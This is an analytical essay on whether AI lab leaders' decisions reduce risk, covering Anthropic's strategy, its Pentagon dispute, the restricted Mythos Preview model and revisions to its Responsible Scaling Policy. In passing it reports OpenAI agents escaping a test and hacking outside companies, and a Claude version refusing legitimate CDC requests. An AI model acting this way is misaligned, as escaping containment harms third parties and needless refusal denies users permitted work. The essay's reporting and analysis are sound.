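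Anthropic also attracted some money that would probably not have gone to AI labs otherwise. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has funded research on AI risk for years, led its first investment round, of $124 million, in 2021. Sam Bankman-Fried, then a prominent donor to the effective altruism movement, led the next round, of $580 million. Together the two rounds come to about 0.5% of the $141 billion that Anthropic had raised by October 2026, according to Mowshowitz. But without them the company might not have lasted long enough to attract the rest. Much of the later money came from investors such as Amazon and Google, which would probably have spent it on AI anyway.

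OpenAI had changed in a similar way because it needed money. Musk wanted it to announce $1 billion in funding at the start so it wouldn't sound hopeless next to Google and Facebook. OpenAI later decided it had to change its nonprofit structure to attract enough capital, and Microsoft became its main backer. In both cases, people who worried about AI supplied the first money, and much larger investors followed.

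### Amodei's theory and a former employee's doubts

In November 2026 Amodei again explained why he thinks the world is safer with Anthropic than without it. Anthropic would publish safety methods, argue for sensible laws and show that a careful company could succeed, which would put pressure on its competitors to match it. He calls this the race to the top. He admits there is a tension in this strategy, because leading gives a company more influence over the others, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He believes Anthropic has handled this tension imperfectly but that its record supports the strategy. He says the company has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission.

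Those sacrifices could show that Anthropic behaves better than a company that cares only about profit, but not that its existence reduces the total risk. That would require the benefit to outweigh any risk Anthropic adds by speeding up the race, and Amodei estimates neither.

*A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024 and spent almost two years there, first training models to use computers and later leading a research infrastructure team. The letter describes Amodei as sincere and Anthropic's staff as altruistic, and traces the problem to their belief that Anthropic is more responsible than its competitors. If it is, keeping it ahead seems good, and safety compromises that do so become easier to justify. By Zarkesh's account, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then aimed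 to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually came to see pushing ahead as desirable.

One former employee's view can't settle whether Anthropic has done more good than harm, and people who leave a company may judge it more harshly than those who stay. But the change in strategy that Zarkesh describes fits what Anthropic has done since 2024, and Amodei's theory that the race to the top works best from the front helps explain it. Zarkesh's account also fits with *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), which describes how the company has fallen out with the AI safety movement it came from.

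Amodei says that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that competitors became interested in the practice when they heard they had lost recruits over it. Critics can use the same point to argue that Anthropic draws people who are worried about AI into building it. Zarkesh, for example, joined largely because of the company's founding ideals and went to work on making Claude more capable. How much this matters depends on what such people would have done otherwise. Someone who would have joined OpenAI adds little to the race by choosing Anthropic, while someone who would have worked on safety at a university adds more.

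### Safety methods, public debate and policy

Anthropic's founding also affected safety at OpenAI, because it gave worried employees somewhere else to go. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, resigned in May 2024 over the company's priorities and joined Anthropic later that month. Such moves could increase the total risk of a catastrophe or just as easily reduce it. To illustrate an increase with invented numbers, suppose two labs each have a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a group of careful researchers moves from one to the other. If the risk falls to 2% at their new lab but rises to 7% at their old one, the total rises from about 8% to about 9%. Having Anthropic as an alternative could also strengthen the position of careful people who stay at OpenAI, since they can credibly threaten to leave.

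If other labs would soon have made Anthropic's advances in capability, they might soon have made its advances in safety too. In October 2023 Anthropic published a way to separate the activity inside a small language model into features that people can interpret. Outside researchers had published much the same idea less than three weeks earlier. Anthropic applied the method to a large commercial model in May 2024, and OpenAI did so about two weeks later.

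Still, fewer people work on safety than on capabilities, and safety research earns less, so other labs may take longer to reach the same safety results. If a lab brings forward a dangerous capability by four months and a way to control it by a year, it could make the world safer despite speeding up the race. Nobody has good estimates of these delays, and a few examples of simultaneous discovery aren't enough to produce them.

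The same research can affect both the safety of AI and how fast it develops. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei, Leike and Legg, showed how to train AI from people's judgements about which of two behaviours was better. They hoped to teach AI goals that are hard to write down. OpenAI later used the technique to turn a language model into ChatGPT. This training made the model more helpful, less offensive and much easier to sell.

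OpenAI's effect on public debate is easier to see. The open letter that Musk signed appeared less than four months after ChatGPT. In May 2023 Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. That November the British government held the first international summit on AI safety. Without ChatGPT, Google might have kept its best chatbots private for longer, and the public would have started paying attention later, perhaps when the models were already more dangerous. But ChatGPT also alerted investors, who acted faster than politicians did.

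The founders' companies have also pushed for different laws. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to test them and plan for disasters. OpenAI opposed the bill, despite Altman's 2015 promise to support all regulation. Musk supported it, and Anthropic said that the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed it. Musk blames OpenAI in his complaint, but Google and Meta also opposed the bill, so it would have had powerful opponents even if OpenAI had never been founded. A year later Anthropic endorsed a weaker bill, SB 53, and the governor signed it. Anthropic's support let legislators point to a frontier lab that was willing to accept the rules, though the bill might have passed without that support.

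## What happened when lab leaders refused a contract or held back a model?

Lab leaders decide whether to sign a contract or release a model more often than whether to start or close a company, and it is easier to see what rivals do after a refusal. In 2022 Google and Anthropic kept chatbots from the public. In February 2026 Anthropic turned down the Pentagon's contract terms, and that April it restricted access to a model with unusual hacking ability.

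The same questions apply to each refusal: what the lab refused, what it cost, who stepped in, how soon, on what terms, and what was different in the end. "How soon" and "on what terms" can both matter. Suppose a product would do one unit of harm a month, and a lab refuses to supply it. After *L* months a rival offers a substitute that does *h* units a month. Over *T* months, the refusal prevents this much harm:

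*L* + (*T* − *L*)(1 − *h*)

Judging a refusal requires knowing how harmful the substitute was as well as how soon a rival supplied it. For example, the refused work might have done 1 unit of harm a month for two years. If a rival's substitute starts after four months and does 0.8 units a month, the refusal prevents 8 units over the two years, half through the delay and half because the substitute is less harmful. If the substitute does 1.2 units a month, its extra harm cancels the benefit of the delay, and the refusal prevents nothing.

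| | Chatbots, 2022 | Pentagon terms, 2026 | Mythos Preview, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the lab refused | Public release | To allow two military uses | General release |
| What it cost | An early lead in the market | Military work, and for a time much more | Nine weeks of public sales and up to $100 million in free usage |
| Who stepped in | OpenAI | OpenAI and xAI | OpenAI, and Anthropic itself |
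| How soon | About three months after Anthropic's decision | Hours to sign, about seven months to replace Claude | Between a few weeks and about four months |
| On what terms | Free to the public | "All lawful purposes", with OpenAI's own safeguards | Public, with safeguards |

### The chatbots that stayed private in 2022

In the summer of 2022, Anthropic had about 50 employees and had just trained a chatbot that awed its own researchers. Amodei knew that releasing it could make the company rich and famous, but he chose to keep testing it internally, according to Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic*. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later. Amodei later said he had feared pushing other companies to release models without proper safety checks, NDTV reported.

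Google held back for longer. It followed Meena with a stronger chatbot, LaMDA, in May 2021, but gave the public only limited demonstrations. Its motives were mixed. A chatbot that made things up could damage Google's reputation far more than a start-up's, and it could draw people away from the searches that earned Google most of its money.

Anthropic and Google both released chatbots in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT, when OpenAI already had the best-known product in the industry. Amodei called Anthropic's decision to wait "very commercially expensive", according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026). Google's most visible loss came from hurrying. In February 2023, an advertisement for its chatbot, Bard, contained a mistake about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Neither company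 fell behind permanently, and by November 2026 Anthropic had a model that matched OpenAI's best.

Anthropic's restraint can't have delayed the race by much more than three months, and may not have delayed it at all. Character.AI had opened its chatbots to the public that September without alarming Google, and a chatbot from another small start-up might not have alarmed it either. Some people have also speculated that OpenAI's staff had heard how good Claude was. This is unconfirmed, but if it's true, keeping Claude private did little to reduce the pressure on OpenAI.

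Google's restraint probably had a greater effect, because Google could have reached far more people with a chatbot than any start-up could. If it had released LaMDA when it announced the model, the commercial rush might have begun up to 18 months earlier.

Hardly anyone could use the extra time from Anthropic's delay. Schools, legislators and most safety researchers didn't know how good the private chatbots were, so they had no reason to prepare. Anthropic could test its own model, but OpenAI decided when the public would first get a chatbot like this and with what safeguards. Once OpenAI released its chatbot, Anthropic could no longer prevent a race by staying out of it, so Amodei's reason for waiting was gone.

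### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the Pentagon told Anthropic in autumn 2025 to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude, and Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions. It kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person in control.

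Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to run such weapons, given how bad a mistake could be. He also argued that AI made possible forms of surveillance that lawmakers hadn't considered when they wrote the existing laws. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and told him that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised these concerns. If Anthropic did not lift its bans by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would either label it a "supply chain risk", under powers that Congress created to keep saboteurs out of sensitive systems, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without them. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Anthropic is too dangerous to use and the second implies that the Pentagon needs it.

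Amodei refused in public on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even if it was unrelated to the military.

The Pentagon agreement was a small loss. At the rate Anthropic was earning in the third quarter of 2026, $200 million is little more than a day's revenue. But Anthropic told the court that the penalties could cost it several billion dollars in 2026, and that more than 100 business customers had contacted the company with concerns about working with it. Anthropic had reason to estimate high because it was suing for relief, and Lin suspended the penalties after a month, before they could have their full effect.

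### Who took the work, and on what terms

Altman announced OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day of Hegseth's deadline. Replacing Claude took much longer. In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On 10 September, Under Secretary Emil Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month, seven months after the deadline (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

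The wait was probably due to technical integration and slow security checks, and had little to do with the quality of rival models. The software company Palantir and other contractors had built Claude into systems the military relied on, and Anthropic's own clearance for classified work had taken 18 months.

Michael said military users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. He was defending his own decision, so this isn't strong evidence. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes of work with Claude at home would take four hours on government systems, but mainly blamed features missing from the government's platform. Nothing suggests the military lost an important capability for long.

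OpenAI accepted the wording that Anthropic had rejected. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* quotes a clause that lets the Pentagon use its models "for all lawful purposes". But OpenAI (2026) also announced three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. It would run the models only in the cloud, not on devices such as drones, and would use automated filters to check that nobody crossed these lines. The contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules in force when the two sides signed it, so that later changes in the law wouldn't loosen it. The blogger drew337494 quotes this explanation in *Perfectly Transparent* but was unsure about it.

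The two companies' positions differ most on uses that are legal but alarming. If an agency legally bought the phone locations of millions of Americans and asked a model to profile each person, Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance would forbid it. OpenAI's red line might too, but the clause permitting all lawful purposes seems to allow it, and an outsider can't tell which would prevail.

OpenAI may be better able to enforce its limits, however. Anthropic couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts or block a forbidden use, so its bans were only promises in a contract. If OpenAI's filters work as described, the company could catch a violation. Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in a memo to his staff, and The Intercept (2026) complained that OpenAI had offered no proof.

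Anthropic's refusal probably affected these terms a little. OpenAI negotiated while the industry was arguing about surveillance and autonomous weapons, and boasted that its deal had more guardrails than Anthropic's. It asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company. If Anthropic had quietly signed, OpenAI would have had much less reason to publish any of this. But OpenAI said that several other labs generally shared its red lines, so it might have asked for similar ones anyway. The military lost almost no access to AI, and the public learned more about the conditions than it otherwise would have.

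The dispute may also have weakened the position of the next lab that refuses. Michael said that, whoever was right in the dispute with Anthropic, depending on one model had been a mistake because the leading company could change every month. The Pentagon now uses several suppliers, so it can drop one more easily. The leaders of those suppliers have also seen how the government treated Anthropic.

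### The court rulings

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and the courts disagreed. In San Francisco, Lin suspended the penalties on 26 March and ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. She cited an email from Michael to Amodei as evidence that officials didn't really fear sabotage. On 4 March, a day after the Pentagon formally declared Anthropic a risk, Michael wrote of a new contract, "I think we are very close here." Lin added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

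The federal appeals court in Washington sided with the government on the other law. In April it refused to suspend the label, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the label two to one. The majority accepted Hegseth's concern that a model with too many restrictions might shut down and ruin a military operation, Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported.

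Lin found that Anthropic had no way to shut down a model once the military had installed it. That doesn't fully answer the concern, because a model can refuse a task without anyone at Anthropic intervening. In 2025, a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic helped fix the problem.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree. For now, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of military contracts, but Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the order to contractors unless a higher court reverses it. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, although their employers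 were competing for the same work.

### The model only Anthropic had

The government was trying to work out how to use Anthropic's newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, while fighting the company in court, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Amodei discussed the model with senior White House officials on 17 April, and news reports said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using it. In February Hegseth had been able to choose among many suppliers, but no other company now offered anything as good at hacking as Mythos Preview.

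Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 but gave it only to selected organisations that would use it to secure important software. It called this programme Project Glasswing and offered participants up to $100 million in free usage. Some sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating the danger.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates two skills an attacker needs: finding a flaw in software and writing an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw. Most available tests measure exploit writing. Epoch AI combined about 15 of them and put Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Britain's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, also found an improvement over earlier models, but cyber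 capabilities were already improving quickly.

Mythos Preview's lead over its rivals was smaller or larger than those figures suggest, depending on the version. Epoch AI found that GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released that month, was nearly as good at hacking as an early version of Mythos Preview. The version that Glasswing participants received was much better. In April it achieved a score that models following the trend would reach in November, so a rival that stayed three months ahead of the trend would match it in August.

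OpenAI may have matched Mythos Preview slightly sooner. In July it released a model almost level with Anthropic's best on general ability. The same month, according to Axios, it revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test and hacked into at least two outside companies. Neither event is a direct comparison with Mythos Preview, but both are consistent with a lag of three to four months. Open-weight models took longer, and Kimi K3 was still well behind at hacking in July.

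Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview. Epoch AI judged Mythos 5, the less restricted version of Fable 5, modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview. So Anthropic, rather than a rival, ended the period in which only selected organisations had a model of this kind. Restricting Mythos Preview may also have cost Anthropic less in lost sales than it seems, because larger models are more expensive to run and thezvi's *Claude Mythos #3* attributes much of the advance to the model's greater size.

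### What defenders did with nine weeks

Organisations began finding far more flaws. Epoch AI found that recorded vulnerabilities in the two most serious categories at 21 notable organisations were 2.4 times the 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May. The security company Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite human researchers, though the model found no new types of flaw.

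They may not have needed Mythos Preview to do this. Project Glasswing also brought money and attention, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if companies had spent as much on using them. The security start-up AISLE said that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used as examples. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, heavily checked data-transfer software whose maintainers had reportedly already used several AI tools on it. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws than the earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that the model's main practical advantages in finding flaws were fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws were serious.

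If the sceptics are right, withholding the model mattered less than announcing it. Companies that could have searched their code with older tools did so only after Anthropic told them that a model much better at hacking existed and would not stay private for long. Axios also reported that the announcement pushed the Trump administration into acting as a gatekeeper for the industry, which no lab could have achieved just by withholding a model.

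### Withholding and warning

How fast a substitute arrives depends partly on what rivals lack. Google had the technology for a chatbot before ChatGPT but didn't want to release one, and ChatGPT's success changed that within weeks. OpenAI was both able and willing to work for the Pentagon, so it signed within hours, and the remaining delay came from moving military systems to new models. No other lab had a model equal to Mythos Preview in April 2026, so rivals needed months of further research and training. A lab therefore has the most influence over what only it can do, but at the frontier a lab is rarely the only one able to do something for long.

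A warning can still reduce harm after the substitute arrives. In the invented example at the start, where the substitute arrives after four months and does 0.8 units of harm a month, the refusal prevents 8 units over two years. If people use those four months to fix half the weaknesses the product exploits, the substitute does 0.4 units a month and the refusal prevents 16 units.

A warning is useful only if someone can act on it. A software company can repair its own code within days or weeks. Amodei's warning about surveillance was in effect addressed to Congress, which is much slower, because only a change in the law would bind whichever lab supplied the Pentagon. In 2022, a public warning from Anthropic might have given schools and governments time to prepare for chatbots. But every competitor would also have learned from it that an impressive chatbot was possible, which might have started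 the race that Amodei hoped to prevent. Keeping quiet was reasonable at the time, even though it achieved little.

Warnings can also hurt the lab that gives them. Anthropic spent two months telling officials how dangerous its new models could be, and the export control order of June 2026 then applied only to Anthropic. The reported weaknesses in Fable 5's safeguards may have been the whole reason. But leaders who expect candour to bring restrictions on their own lab and not on its rivals have a reason to say less about the next dangerous model.

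## Do safety promises survive competition, and do rivals copy them?

Unlike a leader who refuses a contract, a leader who promises to be careful in future doesn't know roughly what the company will lose by doing so. By the time the loss is clear, competitors may have made it very large. The best-documented example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its framework for managing catastrophic risk.

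Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. It set out AI Safety Levels, each of which matched dangerous capabilities with the protections a model would need if it had them. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes the central commitment, which was to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever Anthropic lacked the protections its models needed, regardless of what other labs were doing.

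Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, found that the first version of the policy had a footnote letting Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, greatly widened this exception by letting Anthropic lower its protections if another developer was about to reach a dangerous capability without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to make the case to the US government for regulation.

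### How the race to the top is meant to work

The race to the top relies partly on rivals learning why they lose recruits. Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why they did so, and says this works "almost without fail" once a few people have done it. He has sometimes seen customers and the media have a similar effect.

Amodei names no practice that spread this way, and he can't see what else influenced his competitors. But the mechanism is plausible for practices that cost less than the recruits are worth. Suppose a rival loses ten researchers a year because it lacks a safety practice, and it values each of them at $5 million. It gains by adopting the practice if that costs less than $50 million a year. Writing a safety policy costs far less, but promising to stop training for a year could cost billions, which is more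 than keeping ten researchers is worth.

Recruits can see a company's published policy more easily than the work behind it. A rival may therefore win them back by publishing a similar policy while doing much less of that work. If so, visible practices that take little work should spread first.

### Anthropic's example or government pressure?

Other labs did publish similar frameworks. Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have followed Anthropic, and say many of them used the RSP as a model. But Dubach points out that the labs may have developed similar policies because they faced similar pressure from regulators. The dates offer some support for both explanations.

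| Date | Who published a framework | What governments were doing |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | Britain was preparing the first AI safety summit |
| December 2023 | OpenAI | The summit had taken place a month earlier |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind | Days later, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks |
| February 2025 | Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and, in draft, xAI | The Seoul promise fell due at a summit in Paris that month |

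Government pressure better explains the last group, since losing recruits to Anthropic is unlikely to have led four companies to act in the same month. It explains OpenAI and Google DeepMind less well, because both published before the Seoul promise. They also competed most directly with Anthropic for researchers worried about safety, so Amodei's account predicts that they would move first.

However, the idea came partly from outside Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who later joined the company, worked with METR in 2023 to develop such policies and pitch them to AI developers. The British government also asked leading labs to describe their safety policies before its summit that November. OpenAI might well have published a similar policy without Anthropic's example.

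The two explanations also overlap. Karnofsky found that officials cared a great deal about which safety practices were feasible without slowing the industry down, and that it was much easier to require what companies already did. A working policy at a frontier lab helped show what was feasible. Williams and Freund say these frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. So Anthropic probably influenced some rivals directly and others through governments, although nobody can say how much later the frameworks would have appeared without it.

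Government pressure didn't always work either. Z.ai and the French company Mistral both made the Seoul promise, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), which grades AI companies on safety, still called on both to publish a full framework.

It is harder to tell whether rivals copied the policy's substance. In May 2025, Anthropic turned on its third level of protections, mainly to keep people from getting help with chemical or biological weapons. Two months later, OpenAI introduced comparable safeguards for a new product. OpenAI may have followed Anthropic, or its models may have reached the same level of danger at about the same time. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee whom Mowshowitz quotes, called other companies' uptake of the substance "somewhat limited".

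Exceptions to safety promises have spread too. Six months after Anthropic widened its exception, OpenAI announced that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. METR had suggested a clause of this kind in 2023, so OpenAI didn't necessarily get it from Anthropic. Two leading labs had made their promises depend on what competitors did well before Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause.

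### What the promise achieved, and where it got stuck

Karnofsky thinks the RSP made Anthropic do work it would otherwise have neglected. His main example is protection against "jailbreaks", tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Anthropic needed filters to block dangerous requests. It had to build them into its products, keep them cheap to run, deal with complaints from customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and persuade the companies that resell its models to use the filters. These jobs belonged to departments with different priorities. A public commitment gave them a common goal, and he thinks Anthropic would not have reached the same level of protection without something like it.

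Karnofsky helped run the policy and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, so he isn't a neutral judge. But his account is specific, and he is less positive about security, where he thinks the policy had mixed effects. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) lists an earlier change that seems to support his doubts. On 14 May 2025, about a week before it activated the third level, the company removed protection against theft by sophisticated insiders from that level's requirements. Anthropic argued that jailbreaks were a more likely route to misuse than theft, but changing a standard just before having to meet it makes the standard look negotiable.

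The next levels were much harder to meet. People at Anthropic generally understood them to require protecting its models from government hackers, and the company's leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such defences in time without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. RAND, an American research organisation, had concluded that no company could currently achieve the highest level of security.

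The promise also gave Anthropic a reason not to find danger. If it concluded that a model had crossed the next threshold, it would have to pay for very expensive protections or stop, but it could carry on if it concluded that the evidence was unclear. The evidence was often unclear. More than nine months after activating the third level, and after a large controlled trial, Anthropic still couldn't show convincingly whether the risk that had prompted it was high or low.

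### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic replaced the policy on 24 February 2026. It dropped the commitment to pause when it couldn't keep risks acceptably low, and it stopped specifying protections several levels ahead. It turned defences against the most capable state hackers into a recommendation for the whole industry, which it said it could not commit to following alone. It kept its existing protections and promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It also promised a public list of safety goals, but described the goals as "not hard commitments".

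Anthropic explained that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, gave Time the same reason, according to Semafor, saying it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". This is the strong version of "if we don't, someone else will", which holds that restraint does harm. Anthropic gave up the promise because of competition it expected, and acknowledged that the situation it described had "not yet arisen".

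An appendix sets out what Anthropic would still do in response to competitors. It relies on the term "highly capable", which in version 3.0 meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Would it have applied in November 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it has a significant lead | Probably not, since OpenAI's best public model was about as good |
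| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To delay until its own protections are at least as good | Probably not, since outside reviewers found every lab's protections lacking |
| A competitor has a much better protection that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying | Possibly |

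Only the first two promises require a delay, and each applies only if Anthropic has evidence about competitors that it is unlikely to have. The second is especially demanding because it no longer applies if even one competitor fails to prove that it is careful. If each of four competitors had an independent 80% chance of proving this, the chance that all four would do so would be 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

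The old policy also allowed for careless competitors, but it had a different default. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to start with strong protections and could lower them if others didn't match them. It now starts with weaker ones and raises them if others do or if it has a clear lead. When nobody knows what competitors are doing, which is most of the time, the new policy favours continuing where the old one favoured caution.

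Anthropic has since revised the policy four more times. In April, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) redefined the threshold as AI that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or a doubling of the rate of AI progress plausibly due to automation. The doubling in speed that METR reported at Anthropic in November isn't quite the same measure, because the policy compares progress with what would have happened without significant help from AI. But METR's report suggests that Anthropic replaced its pause commitment not long before the commitment might have mattered.

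### Was it a broken promise?

Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 of the RSP, wanted the policy to push companies to work harder on safety and to test rules that governments could later adopt. He never thought its purpose was to make one company pause. He had hoped for much stronger regulation by 2026. Without that regulation, he argues, a pause by Anthropic would make the company look deluded and help its rivals raise money and hire people. He also thinks a company with a good chance of winning is better placed to propose that everybody slow down.

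He rejects the prisoner's dilemma as a description of the race because he believes some companies close behind the leaders would treat a pause as an opportunity. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader's withdrawal does the most harm when several teams are close behind it and hostile to each other, so his concern is reasonable. But it depends on what those companies would do, and he doesn't name them. He accepts that a unilateral pause could be right in some circumstances, but he objects to promising one before anyone knows what those circumstances are.

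Critics reply that Anthropic had made exactly that promise and benefited from it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance. When someone complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear". Hubinger now says he was describing the conditions, not promising that they would never change. Thomas admits that he and other employees gave the impression of a much firmer commitment than version 3.0 supports, and that this showed poor judgement.

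Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic was right to announce the change before it had to break the old policy, but that it should still face consequences for breaking its promises. People had decided whether to work for the company or support it based partly on what its employees told them. Mowshowitz also notes that under the second version of the policy, Anthropic could lower its protections only after a competitor had crossed a dangerous threshold or was about to, whereas under the third it could be the first to cross one.

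More seriously, Ó hÉigeartaigh charges that Anthropic used its commitments to argue for voluntary measures when governments were more willing to regulate. If so, the promise may have helped delay the laws that could have made it workable. Thomas says the aim was instead to make such commitments easier to turn into law. Both could be true, since a voluntary policy can give legislators a model and a reason to wait.

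The criticism reached a much wider audience on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, organised by the Center for AI Safety, accuses the company of racing to build self-improving AI while it "uses safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public". More than 1,000 people signed it within a week, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*. Some signatories want AI development to stop. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reported that others want it to go as fast as possible.

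Such a mixed group can agree that Anthropic shouldn't be trusted without agreeing on what it should have done. The statement's claim that Anthropic "quietly weakened its safety pledges" is also doubtful, because the company announced version 3.0 and published its reasons. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, has advised xAI, an Anthropic competitor. But whether the main accusation is true, that Anthropic warns of a danger and races towards it, doesn't depend on who makes it, and Amodei acknowledges a tension between leading the field and speeding it up.

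The statement also doesn't compare Anthropic with anyone else. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that a company can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient". Whether a company is insufficient matters for deciding whether anyone should build this technology, but the comparison with the alternatives is more useful for finding out whether it matters who runs a lab.

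### Different labs in the same market

The Future of Life Institute gave the five leading American labs very different safety grades, even though they hire many of the same people and compete for many of the same customers. Labs in the same market would have similar safety practices if competition left their leaders no choice.

| Lab | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety framework, 2026 | Existential safety, 2026 |
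|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | C− | F |
| xAI | D | F | D | F |

In 2026 Anthropic scored 2.66 and xAI 0.65 on a scale where an A is worth 4. The reviewers credited Anthropic with a comparatively detailed framework and good tests for deceptive behaviour in its models. They found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team or any procedure linking a dangerous test result to the decision to release a model.

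The grades rely mostly on public information, so a secretive lab can look like a careless one, and xAI didn't answer the institute's survey. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also notes that the institute campaigns for strong action on AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Those views don't seem to have helped Anthropic, because the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, and one reviewer, David Krueger, later signed the statement against the company. In 2025, a separate rating by SaferAI, a French nonprofit, also put Anthropic first (35%) and xAI last (18%) among these five, but it placed Meta slightly above Google DeepMind. The top and bottom of the ranking are therefore more reliable than the middle.

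Leaders probably explain part of the gap. Musk controls xAI and could order it to build a safety team, which the other labs have despite market pressure. But his public views wouldn't have predicted xAI's grade, since he has warned about AI for longer than most lab leaders. The institute also found that reassuring public messages from the leaders of xAI, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were a poor guide to what their companies did.

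Whether a lab is ahead or behind matters too. xAI had to catch up with older labs, and in the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, players who were behind seemed to take more risks. But Meta was also behind, and its grade rose while xAI's fell. Zuckerberg ran Meta the whole time, so a change of leader can't explain the improvement. Meta published a fuller framework as American and European legal deadlines approached, which suggests the new rules had some effect.

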